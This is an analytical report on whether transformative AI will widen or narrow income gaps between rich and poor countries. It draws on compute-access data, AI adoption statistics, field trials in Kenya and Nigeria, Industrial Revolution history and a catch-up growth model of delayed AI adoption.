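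A country that depends on others for compute can also lose access to it. After the November rule, Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to Nanos and colleagues. Banks reportedly suspended loans for related projects, and data-centre operators with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips. These countries had land, power and in some cases finished buildings, but a decision in Washington halted the work.

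A country with no data centres could lose access even faster, because a cloud company can close an account in minutes. Chips already in place keep working after a foreign government cuts off the supply of new ones, at least until they break or become too slow to be useful.

All of this will matter more if AI can do most human work. In Korinek's second equation, machines count as labour, so the number of chips a country can use would matter as the size of its workforce does now. Nvidia's output in 2026 is equivalent to about 23 million H100s. If each could do one person's job, together they would equal a workforce about the size of Italy's. At 100 people's work each, they would equal 2.3 billion workers, more than half the world's current labour force.

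In that case, a country that rented all its compute would depend on foreign suppliers for most of its labour. It could still be rich, as long as it had something to sell in return and the suppliers kept renting to it. But it would be far more vulnerable than a country that rents AI today for tasks such as accounting.

### Do energy-rich countries gain a lasting position?

Computing can move to where power is plentiful, but at current prices cheap electricity gives a country only a small cost advantage. Nvidia's B300 chip costs about $40,000, or $8,000 a year over a five-year life. If the chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws 2 kilowatts all year, its electricity costs about $1,400 at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. Halving the price of power would save the data centre's owner $700 a year, less than a tenth of the chip's yearly cost.

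Getting power sooner is worth much more than getting it cheaply. If a country can connect a data centre one year earlier than its competitors can, the owner avoids leaving an $8,000-a-year chip idle, which is worth as much as eleven years of half-price electricity for that chip. The main attraction of an energy-rich country is therefore spare power available now, and this advantage lasts only as long as other places have queues for grid connections.

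Many places are trying to attract data centres. Epoch AI's list of planned sites includes a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be one of several computing hubs in the Gulf, a 3-gigawatt site in South Korea and 1-gigawatt sites in India and France. Developers can make these countries compete with each other, which tends to lower the rent and taxes any of them can charge. Some hosts are also in dangerous places. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't stop the global expansion of compute, but could disrupt investment between the Gulf and the AI industry.

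The host country also has less bargaining power than a country with a mine. A mining company can't move a shaft it has paid for, so the government can often demand better terms later. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain". A data centre's buildings can't be moved either, but most of the money goes into chips that need replacing every few years. Each time, the tenant can put the new chips in another country, and the United States can block their export to the host.

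Cheap energy could become a stronger advantage if chips became much cheaper, perhaps because robots built and ran the factories. A chip that used the same power but cost $4,000 would cost $800 a year over five years, less than the $1,400 a year for its electricity. Half-price power would then save the owner nearly a third of the combined cost. Sunny countries with empty land could do well, although there are many of them and competition would limit what each could charge.

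An energy-rich country can improve its prospects by owning part of a data centre instead of only leasing out the site, or by taking some of its payment in computing time for its own hospitals, schools and companies. It can also require tenants to pay for new power stations and transmission lines. If the tenants leave and take their chips, the country can use that electricity for something else.

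## Where is AI used today, and does its use help poor countries catch up?

A country can rent AI without owning any chips, so AI use is distributed quite differently from AI hardware. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, but in 20 other economies a larger share of people use AI. It is harder to tell whether using AI makes a country richer or helps poor countries gain on rich ones.

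### How many people use AI?

The broadest figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), which estimates that 17.8 percent of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026. The United Arab Emirates had the highest share at 70.1 percent, followed by Singapore at 63.4 percent. The United States ranked 21st at 31.3 percent, behind France at 47.8 percent.

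By the second quarter the Emirates had reached 73.3 percent, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026). The United States had reached 33 percent and was still 21st, according to *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

Microsoft estimates AI use from telemetry, the usage data its software sends back, and adjusts for the market shares of different devices and operating systems, internet access and population. The estimate depends heavily on those adjustments in countries where most people go online by phone. The measure also counts a student who asked one question the same as a programmer who directs AI agents all day.

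Microsoft also compares the "Global North" with the "Global South", roughly the richer and the poorer countries:

| Period | North | South | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

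Microsoft describes the gap as widening, and it has widened in percentage points every time it was measured, but the ratio of Northern to Southern use has barely changed. In the second quarter of 2026, use grew by about 5.2 percent in the South and 4.7 percent in the North, so the South gained slightly relative to the North even though the percentage-point gap grew.

We would expect the gap in percentage points to widen early on even if the South is going to catch up. If both regions were heading for 80 percent and the South was a few years behind, the gap would grow while the North was adding users fastest and shrink once the North had few people left to add. Four observations are too few to show whether this is happening.

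Part of the gap comes from internet access. About 90 percent of people in the North use the internet, compared with 66 percent in the South. Dividing AI use by internet use gives roughly 31 percent in the North and 23 percent in the South, which lowers the ratio between them from 1.8 to 1.3. The calculation is rough, and Microsoft's figures are already adjusted for internet access, but it suggests that people in the South would still use AI less if everyone were online.

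Language is another barrier. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little online text for models to learn from. This barrier may be shrinking quickly. Between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, the share of people using AI rose by 31 percent in Laos, one of the fastest increases of any country, and by 43 percent in South Korea. Microsoft links part of South Korea's growth to the release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than earlier models.

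### What do people use it for?

Anthropic publishes the Anthropic Economic Index, which measures how much people use the company's Claude models and for which tasks. The September 2025 edition divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. A score of 1 means that a country uses Claude in proportion to its working-age population. Israel scored about 7, Singapore 4.6 and the United States 3.6, while India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2.

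These differences are much larger than the ones in Microsoft's figures, partly because the index measures the amount of use and not just the number of users. Countries with 1 percent higher income per person tended to have about 0.7 percent more use per person. At that rate, a country with a tenth of another's income per person would have about a fifth of its use per person. Claude use is therefore very unequal across countries, but less so than income.

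People in low-use countries also used Claude for a narrower range of work. Programming made up more than half of use in India, compared with about a third worldwide. As use per person rises, education, science and office work take a larger share. Even after Anthropic allowed for the mix of tasks, people in low-use countries were more likely to hand Claude a whole task, while those in high-use countries more often worked through it with Claude. The January 2026 edition reported that coursework made up the largest share of use in the poorest countries and personal use the largest share in the richest.

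The index covers only Anthropic's products, which the company doesn't offer in China. A country where people mostly use free Chinese models could appear to use almost no AI. And if a country's first users are mainly programmers, the way they use AI may be a poor guide to how everyone else there will use it later.

### From access to growth

The manager of a shirt factory in Bangladesh has access to AI if there is a chatbot on her phone, and she uses it if she asks it to write emails. Her use becomes productive when the chatbot helps her work out why a tenth of the shirts fail inspection and she reorganises the sewing line. National growth rises noticeably only if thousands of managers do something similar, and Bangladesh catches up only if its productivity then grows faster than productivity in the leading economies. Microsoft and Anthropic measure use, the second of these steps.

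Imam and Temple studied the later steps in a September 2026 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, which used records from before today's AI existed to examine how often unproductive countries become productive. Their measure is total factor productivity, the part of output per worker that remains after accounting for capital and workers' skills. It reflects technology, but also management, institutions and how well an economy uses its people and machines.

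They compared each country's productivity with that of the United States every five years from 1960 to 2015, which gave 1,097 five-year steps. They sorted countries into four groups, using boundaries fixed at their 1975 values, and counted how often countries moved between groups. The bottom group has less than 65 percent of American productivity. Because the boundaries are relative to the United States, a country whose productivity grows only as fast as America's stays in the same group.

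Countries in the bottom group had an 11.4 percent chance of leaving it in any five-year period. If that chance stays constant, the average wait is 5 ÷ 0.114, or about 44 years. Imam and Temple did the same calculation for two inputs to production. The average wait to leave the bottom group was 16 years for capital relative to output and 32 years for human capital, which they measured mainly by schooling. Poor countries have bought machines and built schools faster than they have learned to get frontier-level results from them.

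Countries with more human capital also moved up sooner. The average wait was 28 years for countries above the median and 79 years for those below it.

Imam and Temple conclude that the "Intelligence Divide" is mainly a gap in turning knowledge into output. They compare AI with the tractors that arrived early in sub-Saharan Africa and often stood idle for lack of credit, fuel and repair shops. Their more hopeful example is the fishermen of Kerala, in southern India, who took up mobile phones quickly because they could call before landing to find out which market would pay most for their catch. The phones removed the one obstacle that mattered without requiring the industry to reorganise first.

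The waiting times are uncertain. The estimated wait to leave the bottom productivity group fell from 44 years to 30 when Imam and Temple measured ten-year steps directly. Human capital may also be a proxy for something else. Once they controlled for a country's exact starting productivity and its income, human capital no longer predicted which countries would leave the bottom group, although it still predicted faster productivity growth. They don't claim that more schooling would cause a country to catch up.

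Imam and Temple also consider two AI scenarios. With no change in mobility, 48 percent of countries would be in the bottom group after a century. That share would fall to 34 percent if AI made it easier for countries everywhere to move up, but rise to 55 percent if AI mainly helped countries that already had strong skills. Imam and Temple chose the size of these effects, so the scenarios show how much the distribution of gains matters, not which distribution is more likely.

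BIS Working Paper 1321, from the Bank for International Settlements (an institution owned by central banks), finds that the short-run growth gains from AI across 56 economies are larger in advanced economies than in emerging ones. Rich countries have more of their output in industries such as finance and professional services, where current AI is most useful, and they are better prepared to adopt it. A country's mix of industries can change over decades, so this result applies more to the next few years than to the long run.

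### The World Bank's case for optimism

The World Bank is much more hopeful. In its *World Development Report 2026*, it says AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, provided their governments move quickly to improve electricity, connectivity, skills and institutions.

As a claim about income, that would be extraordinary. At 2 percent growth a year, income per person rises about sevenfold in a century. The same rise in a decade would require growth of 22 percent a year. Even fitting a century of 1 percent growth into a decade would require 10.5 percent a year, about what China managed in its best decade. The claim is easier to believe for particular services, such as getting a competent medical opinion to every village.

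The World Bank's blog post *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends "small AI", cheap tools built for a specific task and adapted to local languages and needs. Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, said developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance*. The Bank also warns that importing AI tools is not enough without such adaptation. Imam and Temple also think a modest tool that removes a local bottleneck may do more good than the largest model. They disagree with the Bank mostly about how fast governments and firms can make the other changes needed. The Bank describes what could happen if governments act, while Imam and Temple use figures on what usually happened when earlier technologies arrived.

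### Experiments in Kenya and Nigeria

The best evidence for the optimists comes from trials that gave AI to people in poor countries and compared them with people who went without.

In Nigeria, Martín De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank tested AI tutoring in after-school English classes. Secondary-school students worked with a chatbot under a teacher's guidance for six weeks. They scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than the comparison group on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, which is a large effect for such a short programme. But the comparison group had no extra classes, so some of the gain could have come from the extra hours with a teacher.

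In Nairobi, OpenAI and the clinic operator Penda Health studied a system that reads clinicians' notes during a visit and warns them of possible mistakes. Across nearly 40,000 patient visits at 15 clinics, clinicians with the system made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study found no clear difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. At first, clinicians often left the system's most serious warnings unaddressed. They responded to far more of them after Penda had colleagues coach them and managers began to track their use of the system. These clinicians all had the same software, so Imam and Temple's conversion problem occurs even within a single company.

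In a third, more discouraging trial, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan small-business owners an AI adviser over WhatsApp and found no effect on average revenue or profit. The gap between firms widened even though the owners had equal access to the adviser. Those who had been doing well before the trial did about 15 percent better with it, while those who had been struggling did about 8 percent worse. The struggling owners tended to ask about harder problems, and generic advice may have led them to make changes that didn't suit their businesses.

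The adviser in that trial used GPT-4, a 2023 model, and today's models might give struggling owners much better advice. All three trials are also too small to affect a national economy. If one shop wins customers from the shop next door, its owner is better off but the country may be no richer.

### What can chatbot data show about transformative AI?

Counting users makes less sense as a measure of AI use when AI does the work by itself than when people use it as a tool. A firm that replaced a thousand clerks with agents directed by ten employees would appear in Microsoft's figures as ten users. According to Microsoft, the number of code changes from AI agents that developers accepted on GitHub, a site for sharing software, grew 28-fold between May 2025 and March 2026, from 83,000 a month to 2.3 million. Over roughly the same period, the share of the world's working-age people who use AI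 rose by less than a fifth.

For transformative AI, a more informative measure would be how much work machines do in each country. Spending on AI services and the computing time used to run them would better approximate this, but companies seldom publish either figure by country.

The historical record could also mislead in either direction. No technology in Imam and Temple's data could run a factory, so managers had to reorganise the factory and engineers had to keep the machines running, and poor countries were short of both. AI that could do those jobs well would supply the missing skills, and the 44-year wait might shrink dramatically. Imam and Temple allow for this when they write that AI could help countries catch up by making it cheaper to learn and adapt.

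On the other hand, if machines do most of the work, a country's output will depend much more on how many machines it can afford. The 16-year wait for capital is less encouraging here than it sounds, because it refers to capital relative to output. A poor country can have as much capital per dollar of output as a rich one but very little per person. Imam and Temple also leave out job losses and who owns the capital. If foreign companies ran automated factories in a country, it could become far more productive while most of the income went abroad.

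## How far is the Industrial Revolution a guide to an AI divergence?

Imam and Temple's data begin in 1960, when countries' incomes were already far apart. Most of that gap opened after the Industrial Revolution, which began in Britain in the late eighteenth century. It is the best-documented case of new technology transforming some countries long before others, so people who expect AI to divide the world often cite it.

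### How the gap opened

Britain's income per person was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today, according to Coefficient Giving. The 1800 ratio is rough because Coefficient Giving based it on a range of 4 to 6 for West Africa. The Maddison Project, a database of historical incomes, has no estimate for Mali before 1950. Today's ratio adjusts for Mali's lower prices. At market exchange rates, it is 45 to 50.

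Britain's income had to grow only about 0.7 percent a year faster than Mali's for the ratio between them to rise from 5 to 25 in about 225 years. Asia fell behind more quickly. Average incomes in China and India were 35 to 40 percent of Britain's in 1750 and about 5 percent by 1950, according to the Maddison figures in IntelliNews' *Emerging Asia overtakes the UK per-capita benchmark*.

Few poor countries have income records from the nineteenth century, but Pritchett argued in *Divergence, Big Time* (1997) that no country's average income in 1870 could have been below $250 a year (in 1985 dollars, adjusted for local prices). At that level, so many children would have died that the population would have shrunk. American income more than quadrupled between 1870 and 1960, so a country that had kept pace and still had less than $1,000 in 1960 would have started below $250. Of the 125 countries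 with data for 1960, 42 were below $1,000, so all of them must have grown more slowly than the United States.

If the poorest country in 1870 was at the $250 floor, American income was 8.7 times as high. The ratio of American income to the poorest country's reached 38.5 in 1960 and 45.2 in 1990. If the poorest country was above the floor in 1870, the divergence was even greater.

The 17 countries that Maddison classed as advanced became more alike over the same period. Pritchett warns that this is partly because of how economists choose the list. It includes countries that were poor and are now rich, such as Japan, but omits those that were rich and fell behind, such as Argentina.

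### Rival explanations and what they imply for AI

The historian Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the Yangzi Delta, the richest part of China, was about as developed as Britain as late as 1800. Both were running short of land and fuel. Britain escaped these shortages because it had coal near its workshops and could import cotton, sugar and timber from the Americas, where enslaved people did much of the work. By his calculation, replacing American cotton with British wool in 1830 would have taken about 23 million acres of pasture. Other historians have since dated the start of the divergence closer to 1700, which makes it harder to attribute to coal and colonies alone.

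If Pomeranz is right, luck with resources could decide who leads in AI. Chips are a closer modern equivalent to coal than electricity is, because a few places dominate their supply.

The economic historian Robert Allen thinks Britain industrialised first because its labour was expensive and its coal was cheap, which made machines worth inventing and buying. He estimated that a spinning jenny, an early machine for spinning several threads at once, earned its buyer a return of about 38 percent in England and 2.5 percent in France, and lost money in India. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider dispute part of this account because they found that English hand spinners were among the worst-paid workers in the country.

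Coefficient Giving applies similar reasoning to robots. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year and replaces one worker. It saves money in Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000 a year, but not in Lilongwe, Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000. The robot would have to become more than 96 percent cheaper to save money there. That could happen eventually, just as British engineers kept improving their machines until the machines saved money in low-wage countries too. AI that does office work needs no robot body, so it could become cheap enough much sooner.

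Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson put more weight on institutions, such as courts, property rights and limits on rulers' power. In their account, Europeans built good institutions in colonies where many of them settled, such as Canada, and extractive ones in places such as the Congo. This suggests that well-governed countries will gain most from AI, whatever their wages or resources. But China has grown rapidly since 1978 without independent courts or strong limits on its rulers, so a country may not need all of these institutions.

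Other historians blame empire. India made about a quarter of the world's manufactured goods in 1750 and about 2 percent in 1900, Paul Bairoch estimated. India's share fell partly because manufacturing grew elsewhere, but Indian spinners and weavers also lost their livelihoods to machine-made British cloth while their British rulers kept tariffs low. David Clingingsmith and Jeffrey Williamson attribute the early decline to the breakup of the Mughal Empire and to droughts that made food, and therefore labour, more expensive. They blame British competition for much of the decline after about 1810.

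This history suggests that a country could lose an industry to AI without adopting AI itself, if foreign competitors use it to undercut that industry. Call centres in the Philippines might be in the position of Indian spinners two centuries ago. But trade can't explain the whole divergence. Comin and Mestieri point out that world trade fell sharply during the First World War and did not recover until the 1970s, but incomes kept diverging.

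### Machines spread faster than their use

Comin and Mestieri studied 25 major inventions of the past two centuries in 139 countries. They measured how late each one arrived separately from how much people used it afterwards. Their measure of use adjusts for poorer countries buying less of everything.

| Technology | Year invented | Average lag in years | Average intensity (Western countries = 100) |
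|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83 |
| Telephones | 1876 | 49 | 34 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47 |

Adoption lags shrank everywhere, and faster outside the West, so new technologies now reach poor countries soon after rich ones. But the gap in how intensively countries used them widened. On Comin and Mestieri's fitted trend, non-Western countries used a technology invented in 1820 about 55 percent as intensively as Western countries did, and one invented in 1983 only about 24 percent as intensively.

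That trend explains only about a tenth of the variation in the non-Western data. In the table, the gap is wider for cars and telephones than for computers and the internet. The comparison is imperfect because each row covers a different set of countries, but it gives some reason to doubt that the gap will be wider still for AI.

Comin and Mestieri then put the two trends into a model of economic growth to see how much of the Great Divergence the trends could explain. In the model, the income ratio between Western countries and the rest rises by a factor of 2.95 between 1820 and 2000, compared with 3.9 in reality. Lags account for about half of the modelled divergence in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth century, shorter lags helped poor countries, but the widening gap in intensity outweighed this benefit. If that gap had stayed at its pre-industrial size, the income ratio in 2000 would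 have been almost the same as in 1820.

Nobody knows why the intensity gap widened. Comin and Mestieri checked whether newer technologies need more capital or make goods that are harder to trade, and neither explanation looked promising. Differences in the quality of institutions have narrowed over the past 200 years, so they don't easily explain the widening either.

The economic historian Gregory Clark found an extreme case in cotton mills. By 1910, mill owners in India, China and Japan could buy much the same machinery as those in New England, but one New England worker did as much work as nearly six of theirs. Clark concluded that differences in technology, management and training could not explain the gap and suggested local culture instead, an explanation many economists find unconvincing. Because of the gap, cheap labour gave Asian mills a much smaller advantage than their wages would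 suggest.

### Who caught up?

Japan was the first country outside the West to catch up. After 1868, its government hired foreign engineers and sent students abroad. Its cotton mills adapted Western methods to cheap labour by running machines day and night with more workers on each. But Pritchett's figures imply that Japanese income rose only from about 30 percent of the American level in 1870 to about a third in 1960, partly because of the Second World War. Japan then grew 6.3 percent a year and reached about two-thirds of the American level by 1980.

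South Korea followed from the 1960s. Its government directed cheap loans to companies that met export targets, and these companies moved from clothing and wigs to steel, ships and eventually memory chips. After 1978, China opened coastal zones to foreign companies, and hundreds of millions of people left farming for better-paid work, much of it in factories. In each country, firms started with simple goods that low wages made competitive, then used the profits and experience to make more complex ones. AI could close this route by automating the low-wage work, as the researcher Rasmus Andersen warned in comments to Coefficient Giving.

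For a long time these countries looked like exceptions. Then Dev Patel, Justin Sandefur and Arvind Subramanian found that poor countries had, on average, grown faster than rich ones since the mid-1990s. Michael Kremer, Jack Willis and Yang You found a similar change. In their figures, income gaps on a logarithmic scale widened by about 0.5 percent a year in the decade from 1985 and narrowed by about 0.7 percent a year in the decade from 2005. Even at the later rate, a country with a sixteenth of the frontier's income would still need about a century to reach a quarter of it.

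Patel and his colleagues credit poor countries' catch-up mainly to faster growth in those countries, while Kremer and his colleagues also point to slower growth in rich ones. If that slowdown helped, an AI boom in rich countries could reverse some of the progress.

Convergence has already weakened. In June 2026, the World Bank warned that weak growth, debt, low investment and repeated shocks could make the 2020s a "lost decade" for many developing economies, as reported in Tribune's *World Bank warns 2020s could become a 'lost decade'* (2026). The Bank projects that by 2028, developing countries other than China and India will have gone nearly ten years without narrowing their income gap with advanced economies. Many countries will therefore face transformative AI with high debts and little money to invest, although AI didn't cause the slowdown.

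### One analogy, two purposes

UNDP uses the Great Divergence as a warning. *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), which announced UNDP's December report, describes the past half-century as an "era of convergence" whose gains AI could erode. UNDP wants governments to spread AI's benefits. In a January 2026 essay, Schellekens recommends training people before handing out technology. He cites One Laptop per Child, which gave computers to schools that often lacked trained teachers and reliable internet, so many of the machines went unused. He also suggests that neighbouring countries share computing power and AI models.

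Western countries were already about twice as rich as the rest by 1820, so the essay also simplifies the history when it says there was "almost no income gap" between regions in 1800. The Industrial Revolution made an existing gap much larger, and any widening caused by AI would also start from one.

A month after UNDP's report, the White House Council of Economic Advisers asked in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) whether AI will bring a second Great Divergence. The Council presents evidence that the United States is ahead, including that private investors put $109 billion into AI there in 2024 and $9 billion in China. It then describes the Trump administration's plans for American "dominance". UNDP treats a new divergence as a danger to avoid, while the Council treats the Industrial Revolution mainly as a reason to make sure the United States is on the winning side.

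The Council never really answers its own question. It mostly compares the United States, China and Europe, and says little about poor countries except that they use little AI and might skip a stage of development, as many did by adopting mobile phones without landlines. It also leaves out AGI, the kind of AI most likely to have effects as large as the Industrial Revolution's, although it cites a 2001 estimate by Robin Hanson that machines able to do every human task could raise growth to 45 percent a year.

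### Where the comparison breaks down

AI is spreading much faster than steam power did. In Comin and Mestieri's model, growth in Western countries starts to rise only around 1830, about 65 years after James Watt developed his steam engine. Growth elsewhere takes off around 1870. AI reached 1.2 billion users in three years, and nearly 70 percent of them live in developing countries, according to UNDP's summary of Schellekens's work.

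Incomes could also diverge faster. Britain's lead over Mali took more than two centuries to grow fivefold. If AI made incomes at the frontier grow 10 percent a year faster than incomes elsewhere, the same widening would take about 17 years. A government that spent a decade building schools and power stations might find that the gap had more than doubled in the meantime.

AI is also easier to copy than the machines of the Industrial Revolution were. Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted machinery exports until 1843, but the secrets got out anyway. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left in 1789 and rebuilt its machines from memory in Rhode Island. AI developers have had even less success in keeping a lead. The Council cites a Microsoft finding from late 2025 that seven countries had a model among the world's top 200, and that the country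 furthest behind, Israel, trailed the United States by only 11 months. But as Clark's cotton mills show, a country can have the latest machines and still produce far less with them than other countries do.

Dependence on suppliers could be a bigger problem than it was in the nineteenth century. A mill owner in Bombay who bought English looms could keep running them even if he fell out with the manufacturer, and by 1900 he could also buy machinery from other countries. A company that rents AI from abroad can lose access to it overnight. The World Bank advises developing countries not to become more dependent on any single supplier. Models that a country can download and run on its own chips would make AI more like the looms.

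Poor countries also have more control over their own policies than they did under colonial rule. India's government can now tax imports to protect an industry, which its British rulers had little interest in doing. A state with a large military lead in AI might be able to coerce others again, though. But independence has never guaranteed growth. Italy occupied Ethiopia for only about five years, yet Ethiopia was the poorest country in Pritchett's figures for 1960.

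The most important difference may be that steam engines replaced muscle, while AI also replaces thought. Steam made engineers and managers more valuable, but AI could do much of their work. One example from Coefficient Giving is a Nigerian chemical plant that has trouble operating because the country lacks chemical engineers.

Whether AI would prolong the Great Divergence therefore depends heavily on what causes the intensity gap. If poor countries get less out of new technologies mainly because they lack expertise, AI could remove the obstacle that kept the divergence going through the twentieth century. If the main obstacles are expensive capital, unreliable electricity or too few customers, expert advice from AI would help much less, and the pattern of the past two centuries could continue.

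## If poor countries adopt AI late, does the gap close again?

Suppose that poor countries will eventually use AI as productively as rich ones, and differ only in getting there later. Whether the income gap then closes depends mainly on how fast the leading economies grow. The faster they grow, the further behind a ten-year delay leaves a country.

### What a delay does by itself

In the simplest case, a follower repeats the leader's path exactly, D years later. If the leader's income per person in year t is y(t), the follower's is y(t − D), and the ratio between them is

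R(t) = y(t) / y(t − D)

This ratio is the number of times the leader's income has multiplied over the past D years. In logarithms, multiplication becomes addition, so the log of the ratio is the sum of the leader's growth over those years:

ln R(t) = g(t − D + 1) + … + g(t)

Here g is the yearly change in the log of income, which is close to the ordinary growth rate when growth is slow. The leader's earlier growth doesn't affect the ratio, because by year t the follower has had the same growth.

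If the lag is ten years and the leader grows at 2 percent a year, the ratio is 1.02 to the power of ten, or about 1.2. At 18 percent, the long-run growth rate of Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, the ratio is about 5.2.

The ratio shrinks again if growth slows. Suppose that the leader grows at 2 percent until year 0, at 18 percent for the next 20 years, and at 2 percent after that:

| Year | Leader's growth | Follower's growth | Income ratio |
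|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 18% | 2% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 18% | 2% | 5.2 |
| 20 | 18% | 18% | 5.2 |
| 25 | 2% | 18% | 2.5 |
| 30 | 2% | 18% | 1.2 |

The follower catches up in the last decade because its boom continues after the leader's has ended. By year 30, both incomes are about 33 times as high as in year 0, so the ratio between them is back where it started, but the absolute gap is also about 33 times as large.

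A follower can also reduce the ratio by shortening its lag. Cutting the lag from ten years to nine would raise the follower's income by 18 percent if growth is 18 percent, but by only 2 percent if growth is 2 percent.

Assuming a fixed lag may be too pessimistic, because a country that is further behind has more to copy. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) suggests an equation for countries that import their AI, in which each country closes a fraction of its remaining technology gap with the frontier every year. The fraction depends on the country's openness to trade and its ability to absorb new methods.

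Suppose a country closes a tenth of its technology gap with the frontier each year, and its income moves in step with its technology. If the frontier grows 2 percent a year, the ratio of frontier income to the country's income settles at 1.2, the same as with a ten-year lag. If the frontier grows 18 percent a year, the ratio settles at 2.8, compared with 5.2 for a ten-year lag. The two approaches give almost the same results at ordinary growth rates, but their results differ by nearly a factor of two at very high ones. Nearly all the historical data come from ordinary growth rates, so it is hard to tell from them which approach to use for transformative AI.

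### Coefficient Giving's growth model

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving published a model of what late adoption would mean for the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China, which the model treats as part of the frontier. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) explains the mathematics.

The model divides an economy into tasks, such as driving a truck or filing taxes. Firms give each task to people or machines, whichever can do it more cheaply. If machines do a share f of the tasks, output is

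Y = (K / f)^f × (AL / (1 − f))^(1 − f)

where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers and A is the workers' productivity. The economy needs every task, so it can't make up for a shortage of truck drivers by filing more tax returns. While people still do some of the tasks, each additional machine adds less than the one before, because the human tasks hold up the rest. If machines do everything, this bottleneck disappears. Output is then proportional to the number of machines, and machines can build more machines, so growth can stay very high.

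Automation spreads as the cost of machine work falls. Firms automate a few very easy tasks first, then many moderately hard ones, and finally a few very hard ones, so the automated share follows an S-shaped curve over time. Growth at the frontier starts at 2 percent. It reaches 7.7 percent when machines have taken over half of the tasks people did at the start, 12.1 percent at three-quarters, and 18 percent once they do all of them.

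Poor countries follow the same curve later, because machines are a worse bargain there. Labour is cheaper, while loans cost more and electricity, engineers and foreign currency are harder to get. The lag is

D = h × log₂(cost disadvantage)

where h is the number of years in which machine costs halve. The cost disadvantage is the ratio of machine costs to labour costs in the poor country, divided by the same ratio at the frontier. If machine costs halve every three years, a country with a twofold disadvantage waits three years, one with a fourfold disadvantage waits six, and one with a tenfold disadvantage waits about ten.

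The labour cost in this formula is the cost of getting a given amount of work done, which can differ much less between countries than wages do. In Coefficient Giving's robot example, the wage in Seattle is about 33 times the wage in Lilongwe. If workers in both cities did the same amount of work, and robots cost the same in both, the lag would be 15 years. If the worker in Lilongwe did a third as much, perhaps because of older equipment, the same work would cost about 11 times as much in Seattle as in Lilongwe, and the lag would be about ten years.

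Faster technical progress shortens the lag. If machine costs halved every year, a country would overcome a tenfold disadvantage in just over three years. Latham-Proença therefore thinks a very fast transition at the frontier is unlikely to coincide with a very long delay elsewhere, at least if falling machine costs drive both.

In the central scenario, the frontier takes 15 years to automate fully and poor countries lag by ten years. The ten-year lag is a judgment based on Comin and Mestieri's data, in which recent digital technologies reached slow adopters six to eight years after fast ones. Latham-Proença added a few years because poorer countries also use new technologies less intensively.

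The main result is that poor countries' average income in year 25 would be 4.95 times as high with an immediate AI boost as with the ten-year delay. By then AI adds 16 percentage points to annual growth, and the delay has made them miss ten years of that boost, which gives e^(0.16 × 10) = 4.95. This is slightly below the 5.2 in the earlier example because it leaves out the 2 percent growth that would have happened anyway and compounds continuously.

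The model's equations imply that the late adopters would still become much richer, with their average income rising from $4,200 to about $22,000 in 25 years, compared with about $108,000 without the delay. Their income would grow by nearly 7 percent a year, slightly faster than Japan's did between 1960 and 1980.

The delay would widen a gap that already exists. If a frontier country started out ten times as rich as these countries, it would be about 44 times as rich by year 25. Most of the widening would come late. In the first five years, the delay would cost poor countries only about 4 percent of their potential income, so a finance ministry would see almost no sign of trouble in its growth figures. By year 15, income without the delay would be 2.7 times as high as income with it.

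The final ratio depends heavily on the size of the boost and the length of the lag:

| Scenario | Final boost to annual growth | Lag | Final income ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 16 points | 10 years | 5.0 |
| Machines take over three-quarters of human tasks | 10.1 points | 10 years | 2.7 |
| Machines take over half of human tasks | 5.7 points | 10 years | 1.8 |
| Full automation brings 10% growth | 8 points | 10 years | 2.2 |
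| Full automation brings 30% growth | 28 points | 10 years | 16.4 |
| Shorter lag | 16 points | 5 years | 2.2 |
| Longer lag | 16 points | 20 years | 24.5 |

If the lag stays the same, the time the frontier takes to automate affects when the gap opens but not its final size.

The 18 percent growth rate is the weakest of these assumptions. Latham-Proença took it from Korinek and Suh's simulations and does not present it as a forecast. Many forecasters expect much less. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, AI specialists predicted growth of about 5 percent in 2050 under the rapid-progress scenario. If AI added only 3 percentage points to growth, a ten-year delay would produce a ratio of about 1.35, a gap that would be much easier to close later.

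### What happens after the transition?

Coefficient Giving names four possible scenarios. In the "plateau", growth stays high everywhere and the ratio stays at about five. In the "fade", the boost ends and the followers catch up, as in the 30-year example. In the "singularity", growth keeps accelerating and the ratio keeps rising. At 30 percent growth, a ten-year lag would produce a ratio of nearly 14. In the "convergence", growth stays high at the frontier but is even higher in the countries behind it.

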